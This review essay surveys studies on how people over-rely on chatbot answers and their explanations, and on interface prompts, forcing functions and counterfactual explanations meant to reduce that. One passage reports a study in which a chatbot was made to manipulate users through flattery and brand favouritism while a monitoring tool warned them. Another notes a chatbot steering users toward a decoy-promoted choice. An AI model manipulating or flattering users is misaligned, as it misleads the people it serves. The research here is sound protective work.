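Many chatbots now show a step-by-step account of their reasoning beside the answer. This account appears to show which facts and inferences the answer rests on, so readers can use it as a kind of label. But it may not describe how the model arrived at the answer. In the first study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as a more or less faithful account of its process.

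In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how such accounts affect people's decisions. They gave 68 people six factual questions, each with an answer and its reasoning. The reasoning appeared at once, after a short delay or only when the person pressed a button, depending on the group. Half of the accounts contained a factual or logical flaw. Some accounts ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt, regardless of whether the reasoning was sound.

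People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% of answers that expressed certainty and 84% of those that expressed doubt, so one sentence about confidence affected acceptance at least as much as a flaw in the reasoning did. The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference, but each group had only 22 or 23 people.

The 86% figure doesn't measure how often flawed reasoning led people to accept wrong answers, because some of the flawed reasoning ended in a correct answer. One question asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and both versions correctly answered "no". The flawed version placed Miami in California, then noted that it lies on the Atlantic. Anyone who rejected that correct answer because of the bad reasoning made a mistake. The experiment also had no group that saw no reasoning, so it can't show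 whether displaying reasoning helps.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people whether they could see an error. Each of 800 participants read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had either left its reasoning intact or altered it by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

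| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants noticed most contradictions but missed most omissions, even though the question invited them to look for a problem. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read intact reasoning. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating. But omissions, which participants were worst at finding, were also the most common kind of error when the researchers examined unaltered reasoning from six models.

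AI checkers had the same difficulty. With a prompt that listed the types of error, a checker found 79% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the intact accounts. A prompt aimed at omissions found 90% of them but wrongly flagged half of the intact accounts. If an interface used the second prompt to label missing assumptions, readers would struggle to pick out the treasurer's certificate date among the false alarms.

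Tone had a smaller effect. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Trust and agreement barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But the percentages are too low to cover only the flawed accounts, so they seem to include the intact ones, where reporting an error was a mistake. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

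### Why a plausible account makes a wrong answer more convincing

Readers who can't check the facts can still check whether an explanation makes sense, but explanations for wrong answers often make sense too. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why each of 12 right answers and 12 wrong answers was correct. It produced an explanation every time. The explanations for all 12 right answers and nine of the 12 wrong answers contained no contradictions.

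These counts give a rough idea of how much a consistent explanation should raise confidence in an answer. If half of all answers are right, an answer with a consistent explanation is right with probability 12/21, or 57%. If 80% of all answers are right, a consistent explanation raises the probability only from 80% to 84%. People behaved as if consistency meant much more, and accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations.

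An explanation also tends to make people less likely to want to ask more. When a wrong answer came alone, people wanted to ask a follow-up question in 65.3% of cases. When it came with an explanation but no links, that fell to 27.6%, because the explanation had already supplied what they would have asked for, whether or not it was true.

A visible contradiction gives readers a reason to doubt an answer. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, about 14 percentage points less than when the explanations were consistent. In one such explanation, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could see from these figures that the share was about half. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so some of the difference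 could come from the questions themselves.

These contradictions were easy to use because the texts were short, the conflict involved the answer and the reader needed no specialist knowledge. A conflict between two clauses 40 pages apart would help far fewer people. Kim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that software could find and highlight contradictions. The highlight should cover both statements and leave open which one is wrong. In the Miami example, the conclusion was right and the statement about California was wrong.

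### Letting users set their own standards

Different readers need different amounts of evidence. Clark and colleagues propose that users should be able to set preferences for citations, uncertainty and the range of perspectives in an answer, instead of writing instructions such as "cite reputable sources" that the chatbot may not follow. They describe ten problems for these settings to address, including flattery, excessive hedging and citations that readers can't verify. Among 128 sets of custom instructions shared on Reddit, 92.1% tried to address at least one of the ten. People who post their instructions on Reddit are unusually keen users, so this shows that some users want to fix these problems, but not how common that is among users in general.

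The paper describes a user's preferences as a profile with three parts:

E = ⟨r, p, t⟩

Here r runs from 0, for a user who mainly wants to avoid false information, to 1, for one who mainly wants to avoid missing anything. p ranks the possible ways of presenting an answer, and t lists the aids the user wants, such as citations. The system has its own profile, and a problem arises when the distance between the two profiles exceeds some threshold. Clark and colleagues don't say how to calculate the distance between profiles that include a ranking and a list of features, so the notation helps describe the problem but can't yet be used to measure it.

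The proposed interface would have adjustable controls that persist between conversations, with guidance on the trade-offs. It could also learn from a user's habits and suggest changes. Notes in each answer would show how the settings had affected it. When the researchers reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in early 2025, users could write custom instructions but could not confirm that the chatbot had followed them, and they had no separate controls for evidence or uncertainty. The proposal has not been tested with users.

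One objection is that people may not choose what helps them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated the justification for wrong answers 5.44 out of 7 when it combined an explanation with links, and 3.90 when it had only links. Yet they accepted more of the wrong answers when they saw both. A setting that requires citations could also add links without adding support, and readers may trust the answer more anyway.

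Users can safely control settings such as the length of an explanation or the number of perspectives on whether a film is "appropriate". Labels for guesses, and for assumptions that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong, should probably stay on for everyone. The treasurer might reasonably ask for shorter answers, but a setting that hid the assumption about 14 June would remove the line most worth checking.

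## Prompts that make users think before accepting

Labels and links help only people who look at them. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, people opened a source in just 26% of the cases where one was available. A cognitive forcing function instead requires users to do something, such as giving their own answer, before they can accept the AI's.

Suppose a traveller's train reaches a port at 13:45 and the ferry leaves at 14:10. A chatbot answers, "Yes, you'll catch it. The terminal is ten minutes' walk from the station." Both times and the length of the walk are right, but boarding closes 20 minutes before departure, so the traveller will arrive at 13:55, five minutes too late to board. The table shows seven steps an interface could add.

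| Form | What the traveller sees | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | "Will you catch the ferry? Give your own answer to see the AI's." | The traveller forms a view without the AI's answer in mind, and gets curious if the two differ |
| Wait | A 30-second pause before the answer | The traveller works out a tentative answer, then compares it with the AI's |
| Request the advice | A button marked "Show the AI's answer" | People may resist advice they didn't ask for, and pay more attention to advice they did |
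| State a reason | "Give one reason why this answer is right." | It is harder to overlook a missing reason when writing one down |
| Complete a partial explanation | "The train arrives at 13:45 and the walk takes ten minutes, so you reach the terminal at ___." | Filling the gap makes the traveller follow the reasoning |
| Respond to a question | "If you reach the terminal at 13:55, does it follow that you can board?" | The traveller tests the inference instead of receiving a verdict |
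| Read a critique | "This answer allows for the walk but not for check-in." | The traveller gets a doubt they may not have thought of |

The critique is the mildest measure, since the traveller can ignore it. Travellers who have to answer first, wait, request the advice or give a reason must still think of the boarding deadline unaided. The partial explanation could even mislead them, because 13:55 correctly fills the gap and makes the chatbot's conclusion look sound. Only the question and the critique point towards the missing step, and both require a person or some software to have already noticed it.

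### The 2021 experiment with meals

Doctors used forcing steps such as checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis long before AI advice became common, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had been taught about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases. It also describes a study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

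Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in photographs of meals, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour and less carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient to remove and a replacement, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

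Two designs showed the advice and its explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Three designs were forcing functions. In one, participants answered before seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they clicked a button if they wanted it. Another version had no AI. Each participant worked with two of the designs.

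| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Best complete swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient, from 64% to 48%. But people were still much worse at spotting the right ingredient than they would have been without AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a delay or a button.

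The table also allows a rough estimate of discrimination. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, the averages imply that people removed the right ingredient on about 72% of those meals when they saw the advice immediately, and on 67% with a forcing function. With the 64% and 48% for wrong advice, d′ is about 0.22 without forcing and 0.49 with it. For the complete swap, d′ is about 0.42 in both cases. People made the AI's wrong swap 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, which was not a significant difference. Forcing may therefore have helped people judge which ingredient to remove, but it seems only to have made them more cautious about the complete swap.

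Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Average trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, but not significantly. Participants who trusted or liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This is awkward for companies, since the designs customers like least may protect them best. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers, who typically abandon demanding systems.

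### Questions and partial solutions

Designers can leave part of the reasoning to the user instead of delaying the AI's advice. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues compared explanations that stated whether an argument was sound, and why, with explanations that phrased the same assessment as a question. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the questions made people better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones than either ordinary explanations or no feedback. Few other prompts have improved this ability.

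Questions are well suited to checking logic because the reader often has everything needed to answer them. Without looking anything up, a reader can see that "the ferry leaves at 14:10, so you can board at 13:55" skips a step, but they need the ticket to find out when boarding closes. A question also hints that something may be wrong, so questioning a sound step may lead the user to abandon a right answer.

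*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The result doesn't show whether people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

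The full explanation's advantage makes sense if the explanation was easy to check. Someone who sees the whole suggested path can add up its lengths and try a shortcut, but someone who sees half of it must first work out the rest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. Leaving a gap therefore helps only if filling it is a good way to check the answer. Bo and colleagues' advice with the missing conclusion had a similar weakness, because it took people longer but didn't make them significantly more accurate.

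### Critiques and questions about a plan

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested short critiques called provocations. The study's software helped people make shortlists, for example of job applicants to interview, by suggesting factors for ranking the candidates. Some of the 24 participants saw only the factors. Others also saw a provocation of up to two sentences beside each factor, which described a risk, bias or limitation, or suggested an alternative. If the software suggested ranking applicants by years of experience, for example, a provocation could warn that this would penalise people who had changed careers.

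The Microsoft researchers found that provocations could lead people to think critically about the suggestions and their own thinking. They also found that people's experience of the provocations depended on the task's urgency and importance, their expertise and sense of responsibility, and whether they could act on the critique. For example, a warning about career changers is more useful if the spreadsheet includes applicants' previous jobs.

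This is evidence about reported thinking and the experience of using the tool. It doesn't establish that the shortlists were better. That would have been hard to judge because two sensible employers could choose different applicants. Thinking is also hard to measure. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger found no simple method and proposed a questionnaire. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) has a similar problem. It describes a tool that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a test with four people, the tool seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused, but that awareness doesn't show that they had reused the right parts.

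People may also misjudge which prompts help them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each task, an AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the output was, answered any prompts their group received, and rated it again.

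One group got an assumptions prompt, which required them to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. Another got a what-if prompt, which required them to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group got both prompts, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if prompt brought no clear benefit and may have made things worse, yet participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful.

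A prompt about assumptions may work well for plans because each step gives the user something specific to question. But three of the five plans were faulty, which favors any prompt that makes people more suspicious. The main result is about overreliance, so it doesn't show that participants got better at telling sound plans from faulty ones. Participants judged the AI's output and gave feedback, but they didn't produce an error-free final version, and rewriting a bad plan takes other skills.

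### A chatbot that asked questions instead of answering

A chatbot can also withhold its answer and help users reach their own. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a British government unit, tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), participants faced scenarios that often lead to biased decisions. One group had no chatbot, a second could choose to consult one running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to use the chatbot, but BIT had instructed it to ask open questions, such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?", and not to give solutions.

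In the sunk-cost scenario, participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting before the library offered a better room for free. Some were told they had paid a non-refundable £300 for the hotel, and others £30. Money that is gone either way shouldn't affect the choice, so BIT measured bias by how many more people kept the hotel in the £300 version. The table gives similar measures for all four scenarios but omits the group that could choose whether to consult the chatbot. The figures for the reflective chatbot, and all figures for the magazine scenario, are calculated from BIT's regression results.

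| Measure of bias | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Reflective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: increase in people keeping the hotel after paying more | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: increase in people choosing a less reliable route after one bad trip on the better one | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: change in the median estimate of daily US births when a random number shown first rose from 100 to 50,000 | About 24,000 | About 2,000 | About 20,000 |
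| Decoy: fall in people choosing a cheap magazine subscription when an inferior expensive option appeared | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

None of the reflective chatbot's differences from the control group was statistically significant. The ordinary chatbot reduced bias in three of the scenarios, where its knowledge was useful, but increased it in the magazine subscription scenario. In BIT's own tests of that scenario, the chatbot could recognise the inferior option as a decoy and still recommend the subscription that the decoy was meant to promote. A chatbot that only asks questions passes on less of the model's knowledge, but perhaps also fewer of its mistakes. The trial shows no gain in final accuracy from reflection, and it did not measure whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

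The reflective chatbot did have a significant effect on how people answered a moral dilemma. People are usually more willing to divert a train, killing one person to save five, than to push someone in front of it for the same purpose. This gap was about 14 percentage points smaller in the group with the reflective chatbot. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice the similarities between the two cases and answer more consistently. Greater consistency isn't necessarily better judgement, because someone can have a principled objection to using a person as an obstacle.

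BIT then removed the chatbots and gave everyone two new scenarios, about a cinema ticket and gym classes. The groups did not differ significantly, so brief practice with reflective questions, at least in this form, did not carry over to new scenarios. Drosos and colleagues cite older research by Gavriel Salomon in which periodic questions during reading led to lasting improvements in students' comprehension. Repeated practice may be necessary, though reading comprehension is also a different skill from resisting a bad bargain.

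### When forcing did not help

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues asked 373 people to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the failure was particularly marked among people who enjoy thinking less. The result matters more than another failure on puzzles would, because a biased judgement about violence can send the police to someone who needs a doctor.

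A likely reason is that bias of this kind is hard to see in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends calling the police for 40% of Black patients and 20% of white patients with the same symptoms. Each recommendation may look reasonable, and someone who pauses to think about one patient cannot notice the pattern. They would need to compare many cases, or learn what the AI would recommend if the patient's race were different.

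Changing the advice itself may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), an earlier experiment on the same kind of decision, showed participants eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in each call, and participants chose between medical help and the police. Recommendations from a biased AI influenced their choices. When the AI flagged a risk of violence without recommending a response, their decisions remained unbiased. Like the reflective chatbot, the flag left the decision to the participant, but it added no extra questions.

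The extra effort of writing a response also brought no detectable benefit in the *AI Watchdog* experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors a conversation for manipulation such as flattery or favouring a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. One group had no tool. The others received either a briefing beforehand or warnings during the conversation, and half of those with the tool had to write a response when it prompted them.

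| Group | Followed the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% |
| Warning during the conversation | 53.7% |
| Warning during the conversation, written response required | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning significantly reduced compliance. The simple warning and the version with a written response did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that writing a response made the warning less effective. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

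The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't show whether the warning also made people less likely to follow good ones. The warning didn't lead people to identify more of the manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged any. Some may have become warier of the chatbot in general, and others may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what.

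### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how willing a person is to think hard when they don't have to. Researchers measure it by asking whether someone enjoys demanding mental tasks. It describes motivation, not ability, though the two may go together. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, earlier research found that people high in this trait make better decisions with AI support and benefit more from forcing functions.

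Much of that evidence comes from the experiment with meals. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two groups by their answers to four questions. The table shows how often each group was right when the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, advice shown immediately | 8% | 9% |
| Right ingredient removed, forcing functions | 29% | 26% |
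| Best complete swap, advice shown immediately | 2% | 3% |
| Best complete swap, forcing functions | 11% | 6% |

Both groups improved significantly at finding the ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 percentage points. On the complete swap, the group that enjoyed thinking improved by nine points, which was significant, and the other group improved by three, which was not. Each percentage had a standard error of about two points, so the six-point difference between these gains could be chance.

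Cau (2025) found no significant difference between people with high and low need for cognition in accuracy or mental effort when they made loan decisions with AI support. The psychiatric study suggests that need for cognition does matter. If forcing functions mainly help people who already like to think, they could widen the gap between those people and other users, and an average improvement would hide this. Buçinca and colleagues rightly argue that designers should check for it. A company could report results for each group separately, though the evidence is too weak to justify giving users different prompts based on a personality test.

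### A weak prompt and a stronger one

Here are two prompts that an interface could show the traveller before accepting the chatbot's answer about the ferry:

- **Weak:** "Are you sure?"
- **Strong:** "This answer assumes that you can board until 14:10. What time does your ticket give for the end of boarding?"

The traveller can answer the weak prompt by reporting a feeling. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident when they could use a chatbot, even though it was often wrong, so many travellers would honestly answer "yes". The strong prompt identifies a claim as an assumption and includes a check that takes a few seconds. The traveller doesn't need to know in advance that ferries stop boarding early.

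Several results support the features of the stronger prompt. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues reduced overreliance most when they directed people to the assumptions behind a particular step. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking easier than doing the task. Users of U-Lens, who saw specific doubts with a suggested check for each, wasted fewer checks than people who saw general labels. Danry and colleagues' results support asking a question instead of giving a verdict, at least for logical flaws.

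None of these studies compared the two prompts directly, so it is a conjecture that the longer one would improve the traveller's decision. Recchia and colleagues' study also provides evidence against it, since the freelancers were no more accurate with a list of things to look up. But 20 minutes of research per question may have left little for the list to add, and a traveller hurrying for a train has more to gain from a good suggestion of what to check.

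It is even less certain that software can write the strong prompt. The software would have to notice that the chatbot had left out the boarding deadline, and Park and colleagues found that AI checkers either missed some omissions or raised many false alarms. If it questioned the wrong assumption ("Is the terminal really ten minutes away?"), the traveller would check a fact that was already right and could become more confident in the wrong conclusion. For common tasks, experts could write the questions instead. For example, a ferry company knows that passengers confuse departure with the end of boarding, so it could write a question about that.

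### Drop-out, box-ticking and loyalty to a first answer

Prompts can appear to work because impatient people quit the study. In BIT's trial, 94% of people without a chatbot finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those who had to use the reflective one. Most of the dropout seems to come from having to use a chatbot at all, since both versions took about ten minutes and the control group took six. Those who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have above-average incomes than those who quit.

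Suppose, for example, that 60 of every 100 people are careful and get 80% of questions right, while the other 40 are in a hurry and get 50% right, for an overall average of 68%. Suppose also that the prompts don't affect anyone's judgement, and that only hurried people leave before finishing. If 94 people finish the control version, they average about 69%. If 65 finish the reflective version, 60 of them are careful, and the average is about 78%. The prompts would appear to raise accuracy by nearly nine points.

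BIT tested how far drop-out could distort its results by assuming that the missing people would have given extreme answers. Under the worst assumptions, some effects could shrink substantially or even reverse. The true distortion is probably smaller, but this uncertainty weakens the evidence for both the chatbot's apparent successes and its apparent failures. A better trial would let people skip a prompt without leaving the study, then compare everyone by the version they started with. In a real product, switching to a rival chatbot should also count as an outcome.

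People who stay may respond to the prompts without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate, but a product can't exclude its careless users. The prompts about AI plans had no right or wrong responses, so someone could select any assumption from the list and move on. That was reasonable for encouraging reflection, but completing such a prompt isn't evidence that someone thought about it. The same problem would affect all five steps of Rosenbacke and colleagues' cycle.

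Frequent prompts could make this worse. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found forcing functions can increase automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. A company could check for box-ticking by planting occasional errors and, as people get used to the prompt, comparing how often they accept the errors with and without it. A longer written response is a poor sign of success, since the traveller could paste the chatbot's explanation into the text box.

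A different risk of answering first is that people may defend the answer they gave. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, when people disagreed with correct AI advice, they rejected it about two thirds of the time, though this doesn't show that committing to an answer made them reject it.

In the earlier 100-answer example, with an AI that is right 80% of the time and a user who is right half the time alone, both are right on 40 questions on average, only the AI is right on 40, and only the user is right on 10. If the user switches to the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements, whichever of them is right, the final score is 40 + 36 + 1 = 77. If committing to an answer lowers the switching rate to 60%, the user keeps three more right answers but misses 12 more corrections, and the score falls to 68.

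The same stubbornness would help a user who is right more often than the AI, so answering first suits experts better than beginners, as long as the experts really are more accurate on the task. For everyone else, a prompt could ask for the facts needed to reach an answer rather than the answer. The traveller might list when the train arrives, how long the walk takes and when boarding ends before seeing the chatbot's reply. This would require some thought without giving them a "yes" or "no" to defend, but none of these trials tested it.

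## Structured counterfactuals

The traveller in the ferry example could have found the chatbot's error by asking what might stop them from boarding. A structured counterfactual puts that kind of question, or its answer, into the interface.

Suppose a garden lamp company buys 10,000 batteries a year. A chatbot advises it to switch to a supplier that charges £1.20 less per battery, although switching would add £9,000 a year in delivery and testing costs. Four devices could help the company judge this advice.

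| Device | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|
| Opposite question | "Suppose switching turns out to be a mistake. What went wrong?" |
| Smallest change | "If you bought fewer than 7,500 batteries, the advice would be to stay." |
| Flip table | Each assumption behind the advice, with the value at which the advice changes |
| Evidence grid | The evidence for and against switching, staying and splitting the order |

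The opposite question needs only a text box, but the buyer has to come up with the answer. The smallest change supplies just one answer, which may be about the order size when the buyer is more worried about the price. A flip table covers every listed assumption. An evidence grid suits questions with several possible answers and no formula, such as why a boiler is burning more gas.

### Asking what would prove the answer wrong

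Psychologists have tested the effect of considering the opposite for four decades, mostly without computers. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran one experiment on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

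Most later experiments had similar results. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts a starting figure and asked for their own estimate. The figure influenced the experts less if they first listed arguments against it. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a study in which listing reasons an answer might be wrong reduced people's overconfidence about trivia. Telling people to pay attention, or to do everything they could to avoid the bias, had no effect.

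The method has limits. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong, 2024), 408 people rated a supplier after seeing one of its past scores. Considering the opposite partly reduced the influence of a high past score, but for low scores Wong recommends a different technique, in which people first picture the best and worst suppliers they can imagine. The review also describes experiments in which people explained why risk-taking might or might not make someone a better firefighter. Considering a second explanation helped them read the evidence more accurately, but only if they found that explanation plausible.

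Reducing bias doesn't necessarily help people tell solid conclusions from fragile ones. The review suggests that people may choose a point between two possibilities, or feel less certain and give a more moderate answer. Either would happen whether the original answer was right or wrong, so people could become more cautious without getting better at choosing which answers to check.

The review also offers a more hopeful explanation, that people judge an outcome by how easily they can imagine it. If alternatives come to mind more easily for fragile conclusions than for solid ones, considering the opposite would lower confidence mostly in the fragile ones. This is plausible when users know the subject, but a newcomer may think of no alternatives and wrongly conclude that the advice is sound.

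### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem applies the same idea to a plan. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* describes how the people responsible for a decision meet just before committing to it, imagine that a year has passed and the project has failed miserably, and discuss why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method so that people would feel free to raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

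Supporters of premortems usually cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, because it did not show that the extra reasons were correct. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested premortems more directly by asking 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. Confidence in the plan fell more among people who did a premortem than among those who used other forms of criticism or none. But a premortem could lower confidence in a good plan just as much, so the result is evidence that premortems make people more cautious, not that they improve judgement.

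### Why asking for ten reasons could backfire

People who struggle to think of objections may take the difficulty as a sign that the original answer is right. This worry comes from research on "ease of retrieval". In a 1991 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found that people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, apparently because finding twelve was hard. Schwarz and two co-authors later reported a similar effect in debiasing. People who had to list ten ways a historical conflict could have ended differently came to see the actual outcome as more inevitable.

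The evidence for these effects is now in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly positive results, can fully explain 200 significant findings. It adds that the only registered replication, published in 2021, is consistent with this view. Whether or not the effects are real, designers can ask users for one or two specific objections, which avoids the possible harm and takes less time than asking for ten.

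Software can also supply the objection. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's recommendation. When users saw them only when their trust in the AI was high, overreliance fell by 10% to 23% and final accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting it left highly trusting users worse off than showing none. The researchers suggest that people look less closely at objections that always appear.

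### The smallest change that flips an answer

A bank could tell a customer, "You were refused a loan because your income was £30,000. With £45,000, you would have received it." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this kind because they tell people what to contest or change without describing the inside of the model. To find one, the software searches for an altered input, x′, that solves:

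min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input, such as the customer's income and debts.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input. The model itself stays the same throughout the search.
- y′ is the target output, such as the credit score needed for a loan.
- (f(x′) − y′)² is the penalty for missing the target.
- λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. In practice, the software raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′.
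- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original and altered inputs, so the search prefers small changes.

Pounds of income and years of age need a common scale before software can add up changes in them. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each variable, k, by its median absolute deviation, MADₖ. This is the median distance between people's values and the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

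Suppose the median absolute deviation (MAD) is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, and the customer could get the loan by earning £15,000 more or owing £6,000 less. Dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 1.5 and 2.0, so the software reports the change in income. If the score depends linearly on both variables, combining half of each change would also work, but the total distance would be 1.75. This measure therefore tends to produce explanations that change only one or two things, which are easier to read.

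A counterfactual describes the model and may be wrong about the world. If a model associates a certain postcode with unpaid loans, moving house might change its answer without making the customer any more likely to repay. The counterfactual still helps the customer notice the model's bad reason, but someone who reads it as financial advice will be misled.

### Changes that could not happen

The search can also produce impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a cruder measure of distance, one counterfactual gave a student a race of 0.3, although the data allowed only 0 or 1. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, the counterfactual for another student required an average grade of −1.6.

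Scaling the variables and restricting them to realistic values fixed these examples. The counterfactuals for Black students then included changing their race to white, which exposed a real problem. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, since it describes only one of the things the prediction depends on.

The method also treats variables as independent. A woman might read that her risk of diabetes would be lower with a different body mass index and the same blood sugar, although the two tend to change together. Wachter and colleagues consider this simplification acceptable because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and people can still use the results to check their records for errors. The simplification is reasonable for checking data, but less so for deciding what to do next.

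### Do people judge better when they see the flip?

Researchers long built counterfactual explanations much faster than they tested them. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) surveyed 100 methods and found that only 21% had been tested with users. Many researchers had assumed that people would find an explanation plausible if it changed few features and stayed close to the original case.

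Counterfactuals helped people find problems in one study of programs that learn by trial and error, but not in another. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people saw how a game screen would have to change for a program to choose a different move. With these images, 90% correctly identified which of two programs had a flaw. People who saw the most similar real screen on which the program had acted differently did much worse, and often reported confusion. In *ACTER* (2024), people saw sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure. They rated these sequences as more useful than another kind of explanation, but were no better at finding or correcting the failure.

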